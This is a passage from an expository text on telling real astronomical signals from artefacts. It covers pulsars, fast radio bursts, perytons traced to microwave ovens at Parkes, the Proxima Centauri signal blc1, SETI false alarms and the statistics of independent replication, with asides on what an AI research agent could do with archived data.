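Hewish dropped the alien explanation in the first week of January. Penny points out that his reasons were not conclusive, because aliens might keep their transmitter away from any star, and there might be many of them. But the only evidence for aliens had been that the pulses were sharp and regular, and by mid-January the group had a natural object that might produce such pulses. Penny thinks the judgement was reasonable, which seems right.

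The natural explanation in the paper was only partly right. Hewish and his colleagues proposed that the pulses came from a vibrating star, either a white dwarf or a neutron star (the collapsed core of a dead star, only about 20 kilometres wide). The astrophysicist Thomas Gold suggested instead that a neutron star was spinning and sweeping a beam of radio waves past the Earth like a lighthouse. He predicted that the pulses should gradually slow down as the star lost energy, and astronomers soon measured this slowing in a newly discovered pulsar in the Crab Nebula. The eliminations in Cambridge had established that the source was distant and probably natural, but it took Gold's successful prediction to establish that it was a spinning neutron star.

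### The weeks of silence

Hewish said in his Nobel lecture that he felt compelled to maintain "a curtain of silence" until he had the result of the timing test. Even Malcolm Longair, who worked in the next office, knew nothing of the discovery until Hewish announced it at a seminar on 20 February 1968, four days before the paper appeared.

On 21 December, hours before Bell found the second source, Hewish and the head of the observatory, Martin Ryle, discussed what to do if the signal was artificial. As Hewish remembered it, they considered informing the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and having the matter handled nationally. Ryle suggested, half joking, that they burn the records, because if the news got out, people would want to reply, and the aliens might be looking for a planet to occupy.

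Bell walked in on this meeting and remembers it differently. She told Penny that the conversation was about how to publish a result with limited information, that she recalled no talk of secrecy, and that the little green men had always been a joke. Penny prefers the other version, partly because Ryle still listed intelligent beings as a possible explanation in a letter of 9 February, though he added that it could perhaps be discounted. Both accounts may be honest, since Hewish says the group never discussed the possibility together, and Bell and the professors could easily have come away with different impressions.

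Nobody had written rules for such a situation, and the first agreed ones came more than twenty years later. The group mostly followed its usual practice of saying nothing about new results until a journal had accepted the paper. Bell Burnell rejects the complaint that they withheld this one too long. The paper was based on a total of three hours' observation of the source.

### A burst with too much dispersion

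After 1968, dispersion became one of the main ways to tell a signal from space from a local one. Bailes (2022), in *The discovery and scientific potential of fast radio bursts*, gives the formula for the delay between two frequencies:

delay in milliseconds ≈ 4.15 × DM × (1/f₁² − 1/f₂²)

Here f₁ is the lower frequency and f₂ the higher, both in gigahertz. DM is the dispersion measure, the average number of free electrons per cubic centimetre multiplied by the distance in parsecs. The Cambridge group assumed 0.2 electrons per cubic centimetre over 65 parsecs, which makes a dispersion measure of 13. The formula then gives the 0.2-second lag they saw between their two receivers.

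The formula predicts that the delay will follow a particular curve, which ordinary interference would not be expected to follow. The size of the delay indicates how much gas the signal has crossed, and therefore roughly how far it has come.

In 2007 an undergraduate, Ash Narkevic, searched old recordings from the Parkes telescope for single pulses and found one from 2001 with a dispersion measure of 375. Our galaxy should contribute only about 25 in that direction. Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues (2007), in *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin*, concluded that the rest came from gas far beyond the galaxy and put the source up to about three billion light years away. The burst lasted less than five milliseconds, once they allowed for dispersion and the limits of the equipment. To look so bright from such a distance, it had to be about a trillion times as luminous as any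 known pulsar.

They argued carefully against interference. The delay followed the expected curve closely, and the pulse was broader at low frequencies, as turbulent gas would make it. The burst also appeared clearly in only three of the 13 neighbouring patches of sky, called beams, that the Parkes receiver observes at once. A distant source shows up in one beam or a few adjacent ones, while a strong transmitter on the ground tends to leak into all of them.

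Software for removing interference had cut the burst out of the beam where it was strongest and put synthetic data in its place. Bailes writes that the team would never have found the burst if the neighbouring beams had not picked it up too.

Ninety hours of observations of the same spot showed no second burst, which was still worrying. The lack of fainter bursts in the recordings was also worrying, because sources spread evenly through space should produce perhaps dozens of faint bursts for every one as bright as this.

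### The perytons cast doubt

Burke-Spolaor, Bailes and colleagues (2010) searched 1,078 hours of Parkes data from 1998 to 2003 for more bursts. In *Radio Bursts with Extragalactic Spectral Characteristics Show Terrestrial Origins*, they reported 16 pulses whose delays were similar to that of the 2001 burst. The delays from the top of the frequency band to the bottom clustered around 360 milliseconds, compared with 355 for the burst.

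These pulses could not have come from space, because they appeared in all 13 beams at similar strength, which a distant point source in front of the telescope could not do. All of them came in daylight, mostly in mid-morning. Some did not follow the curve that dispersion produces, and one had a sharp kink. Burke-Spolaor and colleagues named them perytons, after a mythical winged elk that casts the shadow of a man.

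The discovery weakened the case that the 2001 burst came from another galaxy. The burst's delay had been the best evidence for this, but something on the Earth was producing delays of nearly the same size and shape, so the likelihood ratio of that evidence fell. The burst was still narrower than the perytons and appeared in only a few beams. Burke-Spolaor and colleagues replied that a peryton might look like that if the telescope happened to be pointing straight at its source, and they left the question open.

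They also tried to work out where the perytons came from. They first suspected human-made interference because of the hours at which the perytons appeared. But each pulse had a pattern of bright and dim patches that was the same in all 13 beams. They assumed the pattern arose because the signal had reached the telescope by several paths at once, and calculated that the source must then be more than four kilometres away. They called this the strongest argument against faulty equipment at the observatory, and then considered lightning and other atmospheric effects.

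The calculation was sensible, but its conclusion was wrong and led people away from the right answer. One of the responsible microwave ovens was about 100 metres from the dish. The pattern presumably came from the source itself rather than from the signal's path.

*Short-duration Radio Bursts with Apparent Extragalactic Dispersion* (2014) then reported five similar bursts at a second observatory, Bleien in Switzerland, with dispersion measures between 350 and 400. Four of the five came between 10:27 and 11:24 in the morning. The observers noted that no laboratory equipment was running and no lightning had occurred at the site, but they too suspected a source on the ground.

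### Opening the oven door

In December 2014 the staff at Parkes installed an interference monitor to record signals that the telescope could not detect. The monitor was a separate antenna and receiver that swept from 402 megahertz to 3 gigahertz and produced a spectrum every ten seconds. An identical monitor was already running at another Australian observatory, 400 kilometres to the north.

*Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* (Petroff, Keane and colleagues, 2015) reports three perytons in one week, on 19, 22 and 23 January 2015. The telescope was observing at around 1.4 gigahertz, and each time the monitor at Parkes also picked up strong emission between 2.3 and 2.5 gigahertz. The monitor to the north recorded similar emission during the first event only, which was probably a coincidence. During the third, a telescope in India was observing the same patch of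 sky and detected nothing. The source of the perytons was therefore at Parkes.

Microwave ovens work at about 2.4 gigahertz, as do wireless internet and various other devices. The monitor had also recorded several hundred spikes in that range, mostly between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., but hardly any of them coincided with a peryton. If ovens caused the perytons, normal use was not enough to produce one.

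On 27 February the team parked the telescope pointing straight up and ran the three nearest ovens on high and low power, each with a mug of water inside. They recorded one peryton while testing the oven in the tower below the dish. This was puzzling because the tower had shielding and the dish stood between that oven and the receiver. They later learned that somebody had been using the staff kitchen oven at the same time, independently of the test. On 12 March they repeated the test with the telescope pointed in directions where perytons had been common, and recorded none.

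The day after that failure, they talked to James Benford, a physicist who specialises in high-power microwaves. *Puzzling Out the Perytons* (Benford, 2015) sets out the hypothesis he offered them. An oven's magnetron, which generates the microwaves, doesn't stop the instant its power is cut. Electrons keep circulating briefly as the voltage falls, and the magnetron can jump to lower frequencies. Someone who opens the door before the timer ends might let that last burst out.

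On 17 March the team repeated the test but stopped the oven by opening the door. The staff kitchen oven produced three bright perytons, each at the exact moment the door opened, with dispersion measures of 410, 410 and 400. An oven that had stood in the visitors' centre produced six more in the same way, with values between 190 and 259. The method produced perytons about half the time.

### What the tests explained, and what they didn't

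Including older recordings, Petroff and colleagues counted 46 perytons at Parkes since 1998. Their dispersion measures fell into two groups, around 400 and around 200, each matching one of the two ovens. Nearly all the perytons with values above 300 had arrived when the telescope was pointed so that its receiver was in direct view of the staff kitchen. The five that came at weekends, when that kitchen was normally empty, all belonged to the lower group.

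This agreement with the old records showed that ovens probably made most of the perytons, whereas the test alone showed only that an oven could make one.

The team could not say what physical process produced the falling sweep, or why a peryton lasted a quarter of a second or more when the oven's voltage should have died away within a few 20-millisecond cycles of the mains supply. The strangest case was a cluster of 16 perytons within seven minutes on 23 June 1998. Many were 22 seconds apart, which is how often that oven switches its magnetron on and off at reduced power. Nobody could have opened the door so regularly by hand, and the team failed to produce perytons from the magnetron's cycling. They guessed that a piece of aluminium foil had been caught in the door and acted as an antenna, but they had no acceptable way to test that.

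### Why reproducing an artefact counts for more

Before 17 March, a microwave oven was a plausible explanation for the perytons, but there was considerable evidence against it, including two rounds of tests. Faulty hardware and lightning were plausible too. Plausible explanations are easy to produce, and a vague one such as "interference" fits almost any observation, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

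The door test was much harder to pass by luck because a particular action had to produce a signal at a particular moment. The earlier tests, in which the same ovens had run their full cycle with the door shut, provided an essential comparison. If the team had stopped on 27 February, they would have blamed the wrong oven on the basis of one peryton during one oven test.

Benford's hypothesis shows that an expert's explanation can be right in its main idea but wrong about which object was responsible, and that only a test can establish which parts are right. He was right about the door and the magnetron, but he blamed the visitors' centre because he had heard that it lay directly behind the dish when the perytons arrived. He proposed that the signal bent round the dish's edge. A radio astronomer commented on his essay that the telescope's recorded directions did not fit this, and that experimental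 results would trump any theorising. The later analysis showed that perytons arrived when an oven had a clear line of sight to the receiver, and that the staff kitchen accounted for most of them.

Scientists can usually reproduce a signal deliberately only if it is an artefact. Hewish's group could not make a pulsar, so they had to rule out other explanations and wait for predictions to succeed. When scientists can neither reproduce a signal nor observe it again, they may never learn what caused it. Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes (2024), in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts*, recall that two astronomers announced radio pulses from the galaxy M87 in 1980. Several later searches found none, and nobody has established whether the original pulses came from the galaxy or from interference.

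### What became of the first burst

Benford thought that if ovens caused the perytons, the 2001 burst might be a peryton too. Petroff and colleagues checked this separately, and their evidence rules out the ovens in the staff kitchen and the visitors' centre. The telescope was pointing almost due south, so its own surface blocked the view from the staff kitchen to the receiver. The visitors' centre had a clear view, but its oven produced dispersion measures around 200, not the burst's 375, and the centre was closed and unstaffed when the burst arrived at 5:50 in the morning. The burst also appeared in only a few beams, whereas an oven on the ground shows up in all 13.

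That removed one explanation, but it took other bursts to prove that the first had come from another galaxy. For more than five years after 2007, nobody found a convincing second example, and many astronomers became sceptical. In 2013 a team at Parkes reported four more. The brightest had a dispersion measure nearly three times that of the first burst, and its delay followed the expected curve precisely. Astronomers began to call them fast radio bursts. They could not rule out a cause peculiar to Parkes until 2014, when a team using the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico announced another burst.

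The Arecibo source later burst many more times, so astronomers could point an array of telescopes at it and trace it to a small galaxy about three billion light years away. Bailes says this removed all remaining doubt about the distances. In 2020 a neutron star with an extremely strong magnetic field, inside our own galaxy, emitted a similar but weaker burst, so such stars probably cause at least some of the bursts.

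*The Second CHIME/FRB Catalog of Fast Radio Bursts* (2026) lists 4,539 bursts from 3,641 sources, recorded by one Canadian telescope in about five years. Of these sources, 83 are known to repeat, and *Discovery of 30 Repeating Fast Radio Burst Sources and Uniform Population Statistics* (2026) has since added more. Software finds the candidates as the data come in, but at least two experts must confirm each one before it enters the catalogue.

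The 2001 burst has never repeated. Astronomers accept it because thousands of similar bursts now exist and because nobody has found a local cause that fits. A later search of the same recordings found a second burst at a dispersion measure of 1,187, beyond the range of the original search, which had stopped at 500.

### What an agent with only stored data could have done

An AI research agent working on both cases with only the stored records could have taken some of the steps, but not the ones that settled each case.

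| Step | Possible from stored data? |
|---|---|
| Notice that the Cambridge scruff kept sidereal time | Yes |
| See that it consisted of regular pulses | No, this needed a faster recorder |
| Rule out a fault in the telescope | No, this needed a second aerial |
| Look for a planet's orbit | No, the routine charts were not precise enough |
| Find further pulsars | Candidates only, which Bell then had to observe |
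| Recognise perytons as local | Yes, from the beams, the hours and the uneven sweeps |
| Connect them with emission near 2.4 gigahertz | Only after staff installed the monitor |
| Show that an oven could make one | No |
| Clear the ovens of the 2001 burst | Partly, though the match with each oven relied on the tests |

The agent would have been most useful for searching archives. Both the 2001 burst and the perytons went unnoticed in old recordings for years, and an agent could have searched those recordings faster than an undergraduate and over a wider range of dispersion measures. Its success would have depended largely on whether it received raw or filtered data. The interference filter had erased the burst from its strongest beam, and filters that reject anything seen in many beams would have deleted the perytons. Burke-Spolaor and colleagues credit people looking at the plots with noticing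 that the perytons were peculiar and worth pursuing, which an agent given data cleaned this way could not have done.

What stored data can show also depends on what people thought to record. The commenter on Benford's essay suggested automatically logging every use of the ovens and comparing the log with the times of the perytons. With a few months of such logs, including when the door opened, an agent could have come close to the answer without a special test.

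From the records that existed in early 2015, an agent would probably have correctly named microwave ovens as the likely source. But it could not have explained why hundreds of spikes at oven frequencies occurred without a peryton, and neither could the team on 12 March. It might have suggested opening the oven door, as Benford did, based on what is known about magnetrons. The useful next step would have been to ask somebody at Parkes to try this, and to mark the oven explanation as untested until they had.

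## Comparing a candidate with known interference: the signal from Proxima Centauri

In 2019 the Parkes telescope recorded another signal that seemed to come from space. Astronomers never found the device responsible, but they attributed the signal to human technology because they found dozens of similar signals that were plainly interference.

The telescope spent 26 hours between 29 April and 4 May observing Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. The star has a planet at a distance where liquid water might exist. A team studying stellar flares had planned the observations, and Breakthrough Listen also used them to search for technosignatures. In *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest*, Smith, Price and colleagues (2021) report that their software found 4,172,702 hits, meaning narrowband signals above a set strength. Of these, 5,160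 appeared to come only from the direction of the star. After people inspected the plots, one remained, which became known as blc1, for "Breakthrough Listen candidate 1".

### The on-off test and frequency drift

A radio telescope is most sensitive in the direction it points, but strong signals from the ground leak in from the sides. Astronomers therefore use an on-off test. In Breakthrough Listen's usual version, the telescope points at the target ("on") for five minutes and then at a comparison position ("off") for five minutes, three times. A signal from the target should appear only in the "on" recordings, whereas one from the ground will usually appear in both the "on" and "off" recordings.

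The search also relied on frequency drift, which depends on how fast the transmitter and the telescope accelerate relative to each other:

drift rate = frequency × acceleration ÷ speed of light

A signal from a transmitter on another planet should drift in frequency because that planet and Earth both spin and orbit their stars. A signal from a transmitter fixed to the ground near the telescope should not drift, and three-quarters of the hits had no drift. The frequency of blc1 was about 982 megahertz and initially rose by about 0.03 hertz per second. If motion caused this drift, the acceleration was about one centimetre per second squared, roughly a thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity on Earth.

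Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, list five features that made the signal interesting:

1. It was less than 4 hertz wide, and no known natural source is that narrow.
2. Its frequency drifted.
3. The drift changed smoothly over time, as it would for a transmitter on a spinning or orbiting body.
4. It was absent when the telescope pointed away from the star.
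5. It lasted about five hours, longer than interference from any aircraft or satellite the team had seen.

Smith and colleagues give the signal's duration as about two and a half hours, which fits the first four recordings but leaves out a fifth, later one.

The narrow width is good evidence that the signal came from technology, but most likely human technology. The drift and the duration made particular human sources less likely. The fourth feature, that the signal passed the on-off test, was the most important, because in earlier searches that test had been enough to rule out what the software found.

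In this case the test was weaker than usual. To spend as much time as possible on the star, the flare team had observed it for 30 minutes at a time and the comparison positions for only five. Most of the comparison positions were quasars, whose own radio emission adds noise. Sheikh and colleagues calculate that these two differences would make the same signal about a third as strong relative to the noise in the "off" recordings. At its strongest, blc1 was 28 times the noise level, so it would have been about nine times the noise level there. The software's detection threshold was ten times, so the software would have missed blc1 in those recordings even if the signal had never faded.

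The team therefore searched again with a lower threshold. They shifted each row of the data to cancel the expected drift, then added the rows so a faint signal would build up. Eight of the nine "off" recordings showed nothing. The ninth contained a faint signal near the right frequency, but it did not drift, and the team judged it inconclusive.

### Looking for a known source

The telescope's logs showed normal operation. Australia reserves the frequencies around 982 megahertz for aircraft navigation, and the national register listed no transmitter at the frequency of blc1. Checking the register ruled out only registered transmitters that were working as intended.

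The team then compared the drift with that of moving transmitters. Over the five hours the frequency rose by about 400 hertz, which corresponds to a change in speed of about 440 kilometres an hour along the line of sight. Cars on the nearby highway and aircraft flying between cities could not have caused this, because anything moving fast enough to produce the drift would not have stayed nearby for five hours. Satellites in low orbits circle the Earth in about 90 minutes, so they would not have stayed in view long enough, and the drift of those in higher orbits would have changed too quickly. Distant space probes came closer to the right drift, but none matched it and none was in the telescope's beam.

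By coincidence, a small asteroid, 2019 GG3, had passed the Earth four days earlier and was within one degree of Proxima Centauri during the observations. The frequency of a signal transmitted from it would have drifted in the opposite direction. The team also modelled reflections off the asteroid from transmitters all over the Earth, and none matched the signal.

Comparing the drift with what an alien transmitter might produce was less useful. The drift did not match the Earth's motion, so the source was not a fixed-frequency transmitter at rest among the stars. But the orbit of the planet Proxima b could produce drifts up to 100 times larger than the one observed, its unknown rotation could add more, and aliens could also change the frequency deliberately. Almost any drift would have been compatible with a transmitter in that system, so a compatible drift was very weak evidence for one.

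Observing the star again did not settle the matter either. The team tried on three days in November 2020, about 18 months after the signal. They tried again from 29 April to 3 May 2021, for 12 hours a day, with the original equipment and pattern of pointings. They found nothing within 2 kilohertz of the signal's frequency, but a transmission may be intermittent, just as interference may.

### Lookalikes at other frequencies

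The decisive evidence came from other recordings and other frequencies. The team first searched about 7,000 archived observations from the same receiver, most of them of other stars, for signals close to 982 megahertz. They found four similar signals from later days of the Proxima Centauri campaign, each too faint for the software to report. A fifth had appeared four days before blc1, when the telescope was observing a different star. Three of the five were clearly present in "off" recordings, and the other two were inconclusive.

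Next they looked at the hits from the same hours as blc1, at every frequency the receiver covered. If a moving device transmits on several frequencies, each signal drifts in proportion to its frequency, so they selected hits with the same ratio of drift to frequency as blc1. There were 111 besides blc1, and 36 of these closely resembled it in shape over the full five hours. The team then searched for hits that drifted the opposite way and found 27 more, which followed the same curve as blc1 but with the frequency falling instead of rising. All 63 lookalikes appeared in "off" recordings, so they were all interference.

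Intermodulation explains how one source of interference can produce so many copies. When two radio signals pass through an electronic component whose output is not exactly proportional to its input, the component produces new signals at the sums and differences of the original frequencies and their multiples. Suppose a steady signal at 1,000 megahertz mixes with one at 10 megahertz whose frequency is slowly rising. The new signals include one at 1,010 megahertz, which also rises, and one at 990 megahertz, which falls by the same amount, so the two are mirror images on a plot of frequency over time.

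If this explanation is right, a strong, non-drifting signal should lie between the ordinary lookalikes and the mirrored ones. Sheikh and colleagues had identified three groups of lookalikes from their shapes and spacings. For two groups, they found this signal within a few hertz of the predicted frequencies, 1,400 and 1,200 megahertz. For the third, they expected one at 1,332 megahertz but found only an extremely faint one, perhaps because another oscillator was involved.

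None of these groups included blc1, so the team had to link it to the lookalikes another way. Digital electronics contain clock oscillators, which produce regular electrical pulses that keep their parts synchronized. Some of the lookalikes had spacings that matched a clock at 2.000004 megahertz. The gaps between blc1 and three lookalikes, near 712, 856 and 1,062 megahertz, were also whole multiples of that frequency (135, 63 and 40 times). The matches were accurate to roughly 100 hertz. One such match might have been luck, because the team had examined many possible spacings, but three are hard to dismiss. The lookalikes at 712 and 856 megahertz also appeared in four of the five other recordings of blc1, and were mostly absent when blc1 was absent.

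Together, these findings are strong evidence that blc1 came from human electronics, but they don't identify the device. The team also did not reproduce blc1, whereas earlier researchers had reproduced the perytons. The team thinks the original signals came from outside the receiver, because the lookalikes appeared across all three of its separate digitising cards. It cannot explain in detail why blc1 faded whenever the telescope turned away. The lookalikes varied in brightness in many different ways, and blc1's variation happened to match the telescope's pointing schedule.

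### How the search selected one member of the family

The software had detected the lookalikes but rejected them because they failed the on-off test, which blc1 passed. Sheikh and colleagues estimate that the interference may have produced hundreds of signals, from which the search picked out the most interesting.

Suppose the family contained 300 signals, and each had an independent 1 in 100 chance of fading at the right times. The chance that at least one would pass the test is 95 percent. This is the look-elsewhere effect again. The size of the family was visible only in the hits that the software had thrown out.

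### A checklist for the next candidate

Earlier SETI projects had relied heavily on observing the target again. Sheikh and colleagues turned their investigation into ten steps. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) reports that these became Breakthrough Listen's standard procedure. The right-hand column below gives equivalents for other fields.

| Step | For a narrowband radio signal | For any anomaly |
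|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that the telescope and recorder worked | Check the instrument, files and code |
| 2 | Look for the signal in "off" recordings at a lower threshold | Look for the effect in control data with a more sensitive test |
| 3 | Check catalogued interference at the site | Check lists of known objects and known faults |
| 4 | Compare the drift with human technology | Compare the behaviour with that of ordinary causes |
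| 5 | Compare the drift with the target's expected motion | Compare it with what the claimed cause predicts |
| 6 | Search the observatory's archive for the signal | Search past data from the same source |
| 7 | Search other frequencies for similar signals | Search the rest of the dataset for similar patterns |
| 8 | Assess whether the similar signals share its origin | The same |
| 9 | If they do, find out whether they are interference | If they do, find out whether they are artefacts |
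| 10 | Observe again, with the same and other telescopes | Repeat the work, with the same and other methods |

Frequency drift and "off" pointings are specific to radio astronomy, and the original wording suits a long-lasting signal seen by a single dish. The other steps apply to other fields with little change. For example, an AI agent that finds an odd pattern in one group of patients can look for it in other groups, including some where the proposed cause could not be at work. Sheikh and colleagues also allow astronomers to observe again earlier in the sequence if that takes few resources.

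The third step is easy to skip. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which catalogues asteroids and comets, designated a new near-Earth object, 2018 CN41, after someone linked old sightings in its archive. Croft recounts that the object turned out to be the upper stage of a Falcon Heavy rocket carrying a Tesla Roadster, and the center withdrew the designation. The sightings were real and the orbit was good enough to identify the object, so more observations would only have confirmed that something was there. Checking a list of launched spacecraft would have prevented the mistake. The equivalent check for blc1 found nothing because nobody registers accidental interference.

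### Automating the comparison

The search for lookalikes of blc1 involved a lot of inspection by eye. Ma, Croft and colleagues (2023) describe a tool to shorten this work in *A Deep Neural Network Based Reverse Radio Spectrogram Search Algorithm*. It is similar to a search engine that finds pictures resembling one the user supplies. They trained a neural network on about two million snippets of spectrogram to compress each one into a short list of numbers from which it could roughly redraw the original. The software compares the candidate's list with those of the archived snippets and returns the closest matches. Users can include the frequency in the comparison to find signals from the same part of the band.

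The tool ran about 20 times faster than an older image-matching method, partly because it used more suitable hardware. The older method also tended to match noise with noise. On a standard measure of how well a method groups similar signals, the network scored higher than the alternatives but still slightly below zero, on a scale from minus one to one. Ma and colleagues attribute the low score partly to test signals that varied smoothly and so did not form distinct groups.

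The published version of the tool compared single snippets, not whole sequences of "on" and "off" recordings. A search for similar shapes would not necessarily return reversed ones, so the tool might also have missed the mirrored lookalikes of blc1, which the team found because someone thought of changing the sign.

*Anomaly Detection and Radio-frequency Interference Classification with Unsupervised Learning* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, called GLOBULAR, which removes the common kinds of interference before the on-off test. It describes each hit by 13 numbers, such as its frequency, drift, width and strength. An algorithm then groups hits with similar numbers and keeps only the hits that fit no group. On data from a search of 97 nearby galaxies, eight rounds of grouping cut the false hits by 93.1 percent, from 1,917,903 to 132,885. False events,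 which are the false hits that also pass the on-off test, fell by 99.3 percent, from 288 to two. Neither was a convincing candidate.

It is unclear whether GLOBULAR would have caught blc1. It works on random batches of about 3,000 hits, and blc1 and its 63 lookalikes were scattered among more than four million. Most batches would have held at most one of them, which is too few to form a group. Jacobson-Bell and colleagues recognise that batching can split small groups, so they reshuffle the remaining hits after each round to reduce the problem.

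The anomaly search by Pardo and colleagues, which reduced about 100 billion snippets to some 20,000 for inspection by eye, was based on the on-off test. For each set of six recordings, the software calculated how closely every pair matched and placed the result on a two-dimensional map. The team had simulated more than a million signals to find where "on"-only signals fall on this map, and they kept the real data that landed in the same region. This step would probably have kept a signal like blc1, because blc1 appeared only in the "on" recordings. Somebody still has to compare the signals that pass such a filter with known interference, and Breakthrough Listen has begun to try language models for part of that vetting.

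### What the filters throw away

Any of these filters can discard a real signal. Jacobson-Bell and colleagues measured the loss by adding 100 artificial signals to their data. The standard software recovered 86 of them on its own, but only 69 when GLOBULAR ran first. Running GLOBULAR therefore lost about a fifth of the signals that the standard search would have found, though Croft describes the recovery rate as only slightly lower. In most cases GLOBULAR had removed the signal from just one of the three "on" recordings, which was enough to disqualify it. The artificial signals were strong and had a familiar shape, and the method included specific measures to protect such signals. Losses could be larger among stranger signals, but nobody has measured them.

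*A Technosignature Survey Of The Anti-Solar Point* (Gerrard and Sheikh, 2026) uses the Allen Telescope Array to observe the part of the sky directly opposite the Sun, from which aliens could see the Earth pass in front of the Sun. The array can observe the target and another position at the same time, using two beams. Comparing the beams should rule out interference that happens to fade when a telescope points away from its target, as blc1 did.

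The survey's software found 168.7 million hits and reduced them to 11,212 plots. By September 2026, people had inspected all of the plots, sorted most of them into categories and identified 25 signals of interest. These await further observation, but as with blc1, comparing the signals can already help identify their source. Fourteen of the 25 came from a single pointing and lay within about 0.1 megahertz of one another, which suggests that they share a source.

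To reduce the number of hits, Gerrard and Sheikh ignored about 14 percent of the frequencies they had recorded, because interference there was so heavy. This removed more than half of the hits, but it also meant that the survey could not have found a transmission at those frequencies, however strong.

A filter that only hides data does limited harm, because someone can change the settings and search again. Croft reports that in 2023 a neural network found eight new candidates in Green Bank recordings that older software had already searched. Another network found 72 previously missed pulses from a repeating fast radio burst.

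Once the data is deleted, nobody can go back and correct the filter's mistakes. Breakthrough Listen's recorders at Green Bank could capture up to 86 terabytes an hour, far too much to keep. MacMahon and Czech explain that the programme usually deleted the raw recordings after converting them into spectrograms, which it kept. Those spectrograms were enough to explain blc1. Some newer systems keep less. At the MeerKAT array in South Africa, the programme saves a list of hits and short pieces of raw data around them. The four faint repeats of blc1 from the same week never reached the threshold for a hit, so a system like that would have deleted them. Sheikh and colleagues warned in 2021 that saving only small pieces of data around each event could lose the context that reveals interference.

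Croft recommends keeping a small sample of the rejected data for audit, along with the model version and thresholds used. An audit would reveal if a filter had started rejecting a whole class of good signals, for instance after the interference at a site changed. It could not rule out the loss of rare signals. If auditors checked 10,000 rejected snippets at random and found no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that the error rate was below about three in 10,000, which would still allow up to about 30 million mistakes among 100 billion snippets.

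## Confirmation by an independent instrument or team

After the strictest corrections for chance, the AI agent that tested 10,000 hypotheses still had 8 true findings and 10 false ones caused by faults such as bugs and mislabelled files, so about 44 percent of its findings were true. If all 18 go to a second check that detects a true effect with probability 0.8, 6.4 of the true findings will pass on average. If the check misses 5 percent of the false findings, 0.5 of them will also pass on average, and about 93 percent of the findings that pass will be true. But if the check shares some of the original work's faults and misses half of the false findings, 5 of them will pass on average, and only about 56 percent of the findings that pass will be true.

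By Bayes' rule, passing the first kind of check multiplies by 16 the odds that a finding is real rather than an artefact, while passing the second kind multiplies them by only 1.6. Both kinds recognise true effects equally well, each missing 1.6 of them. They differ only in how often they repeat the original work's errors.

### Four ways to repeat a result

Scientists use "replication" for several procedures that differ in how much of the original work they replace.

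| Procedure | Faults it can reveal | Faults it will probably repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the same code on the same data | Reported numbers that the code does not produce, missing files, results that vary from run to run | Bugs, poor choices of method, bad data |
| Reanalyse the same data with new code | Bugs, and choices of method that favoured the result | Bad data, and chance patterns in the data |
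| Take new data with the same instrument | Chance patterns, one-off recording errors, passing interference | Lasting faults in the instrument or its surroundings |
| Use another instrument and another team | Faults in the first instrument, its site or the first team's habits | Faults in any equipment, data or assumptions that the two teams share |

An AI agent can often do the first two checks in minutes. They are worth doing, but neither would reveal a faulty detector, and new data from the same instrument may not either. The Parkes telescope recorded perytons for 17 years. Each new one was further evidence that perytons were real signals, but not that they came from the sky, because the microwave ovens that produced them were still there.

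A second measurement is independent of the first only in the parts that differ. Two laboratories that use the same contaminated reagent, for example, can get the same wrong answer. Asking which faults two measurements could share is therefore more useful than asking whether they are independent in general.

### The false alarm of June 1997

In late June 1997, Project Phoenix, a search run by the SETI Institute in California, picked up a narrowband signal with a 140-foot dish at Green Bank. The signal disappeared when the dish turned away from the target star and reappeared when it turned back. The team repeated this test for hours with the same result. According to *Aliens on Line 1*, a first-hand account in Air & Space, no other signal in years of searching had looked so promising.

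The source was SOHO, a solar observation satellite about a million miles from Earth with a 10-watt transmitter. Shostak (1997), in *Media Reaction to a SETI Success*, attributes the mistake to the satellite's position relative to the dish's side lobes, directions away from the target in which a dish is still slightly sensitive. When the dish moved, its side lobes moved too, so the satellite's signal faded just as a signal from the star would have. Repeating the test made the signal look more convincing, even though every repetition had this same flaw.

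Phoenix normally verified its signals with a second antenna in Woodbury, Georgia, but that antenna had been out of service for a few days. A different dish has different side lobes, so SOHO's signal would probably not have appeared there when the dish pointed at the star and disappeared when it pointed away. As the star set, the team considered asking an observatory in Europe or Australia to take over, but they weren't confident enough in the signal. Meanwhile, team member John Dreher was comparing its frequency with those of known satellites. He identified SOHO the next day, after a newspaper reporter had telephoned.

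The team had followed the signal for nearly a day. A list of satellites eventually explained it, but only because the list included SOHO. The second antenna could have exposed even an uncatalogued satellite.

### Eight signals that did not return

A later search at Green Bank shows what different kinds of repetition can and can't establish. Ma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars*, trained a neural network on simulated signals added to real recordings, then ran it on 480 hours of observations, most of which older software had already searched. It returned about 2.9 million signals of interest. The team discarded frequencies with the heaviest interference and kept only signals their software rated above 90 percent, which left 20,515. They inspected these by eye and chose eight, from the directions of five stars between 30 and 90 light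 years away. Two earlier searches had covered the same five stars and found nothing similar.

On 21 May 2022, more than five years after the original recordings, the team observed the five stars again with the same telescope and set-up. The software returned 72 events, none of which resembled the eight signals. Ma and colleagues concluded only that the signals were "not persistent in time" and left their cause open.

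That was the right conclusion. A transmitter that was always on and as strong as before should have appeared again, so the failure to detect the signal a second time is good evidence against one. It is much weaker evidence against a transmitter that is on only some of the time. If an alien transmitter pointed at the Earth 10 percent of the time, a single short observation would miss it nine times in ten. Passing interference would also be absent from most later observations, so the failure would hardly change the odds between such a transmitter and interference. Astronomers would need 29 observations at unrelated times to have a 95 percent chance of detecting the transmitter at least once.

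Nobody has ruled out the eight signals, but that alone is not a reason to still consider them promising. They were very unlikely to be extraterrestrial to begin with, and interference had produced millions of other signals in the same recordings. Two of the eight came from observations of the same star, drifted at the same rate and were almost exactly four megahertz apart. This could be a coincidence, but similar regular spacing helped link blc1 to human electronics.

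Croft reports that an unrelated algorithm has since searched recordings of 2,841 targets from the Green Bank archive and found five of the eight signals again. Those five are therefore unlikely to be artifacts of the neural network. But both methods used the same recordings, so their agreement isn't evidence that the signals came from the stars rather than from something near the telescope.

If a source may not return, a second telescope is most useful when it is already observing as the signal arrives. The telescope in India was already observing during the third peryton of January 2015.

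### Neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

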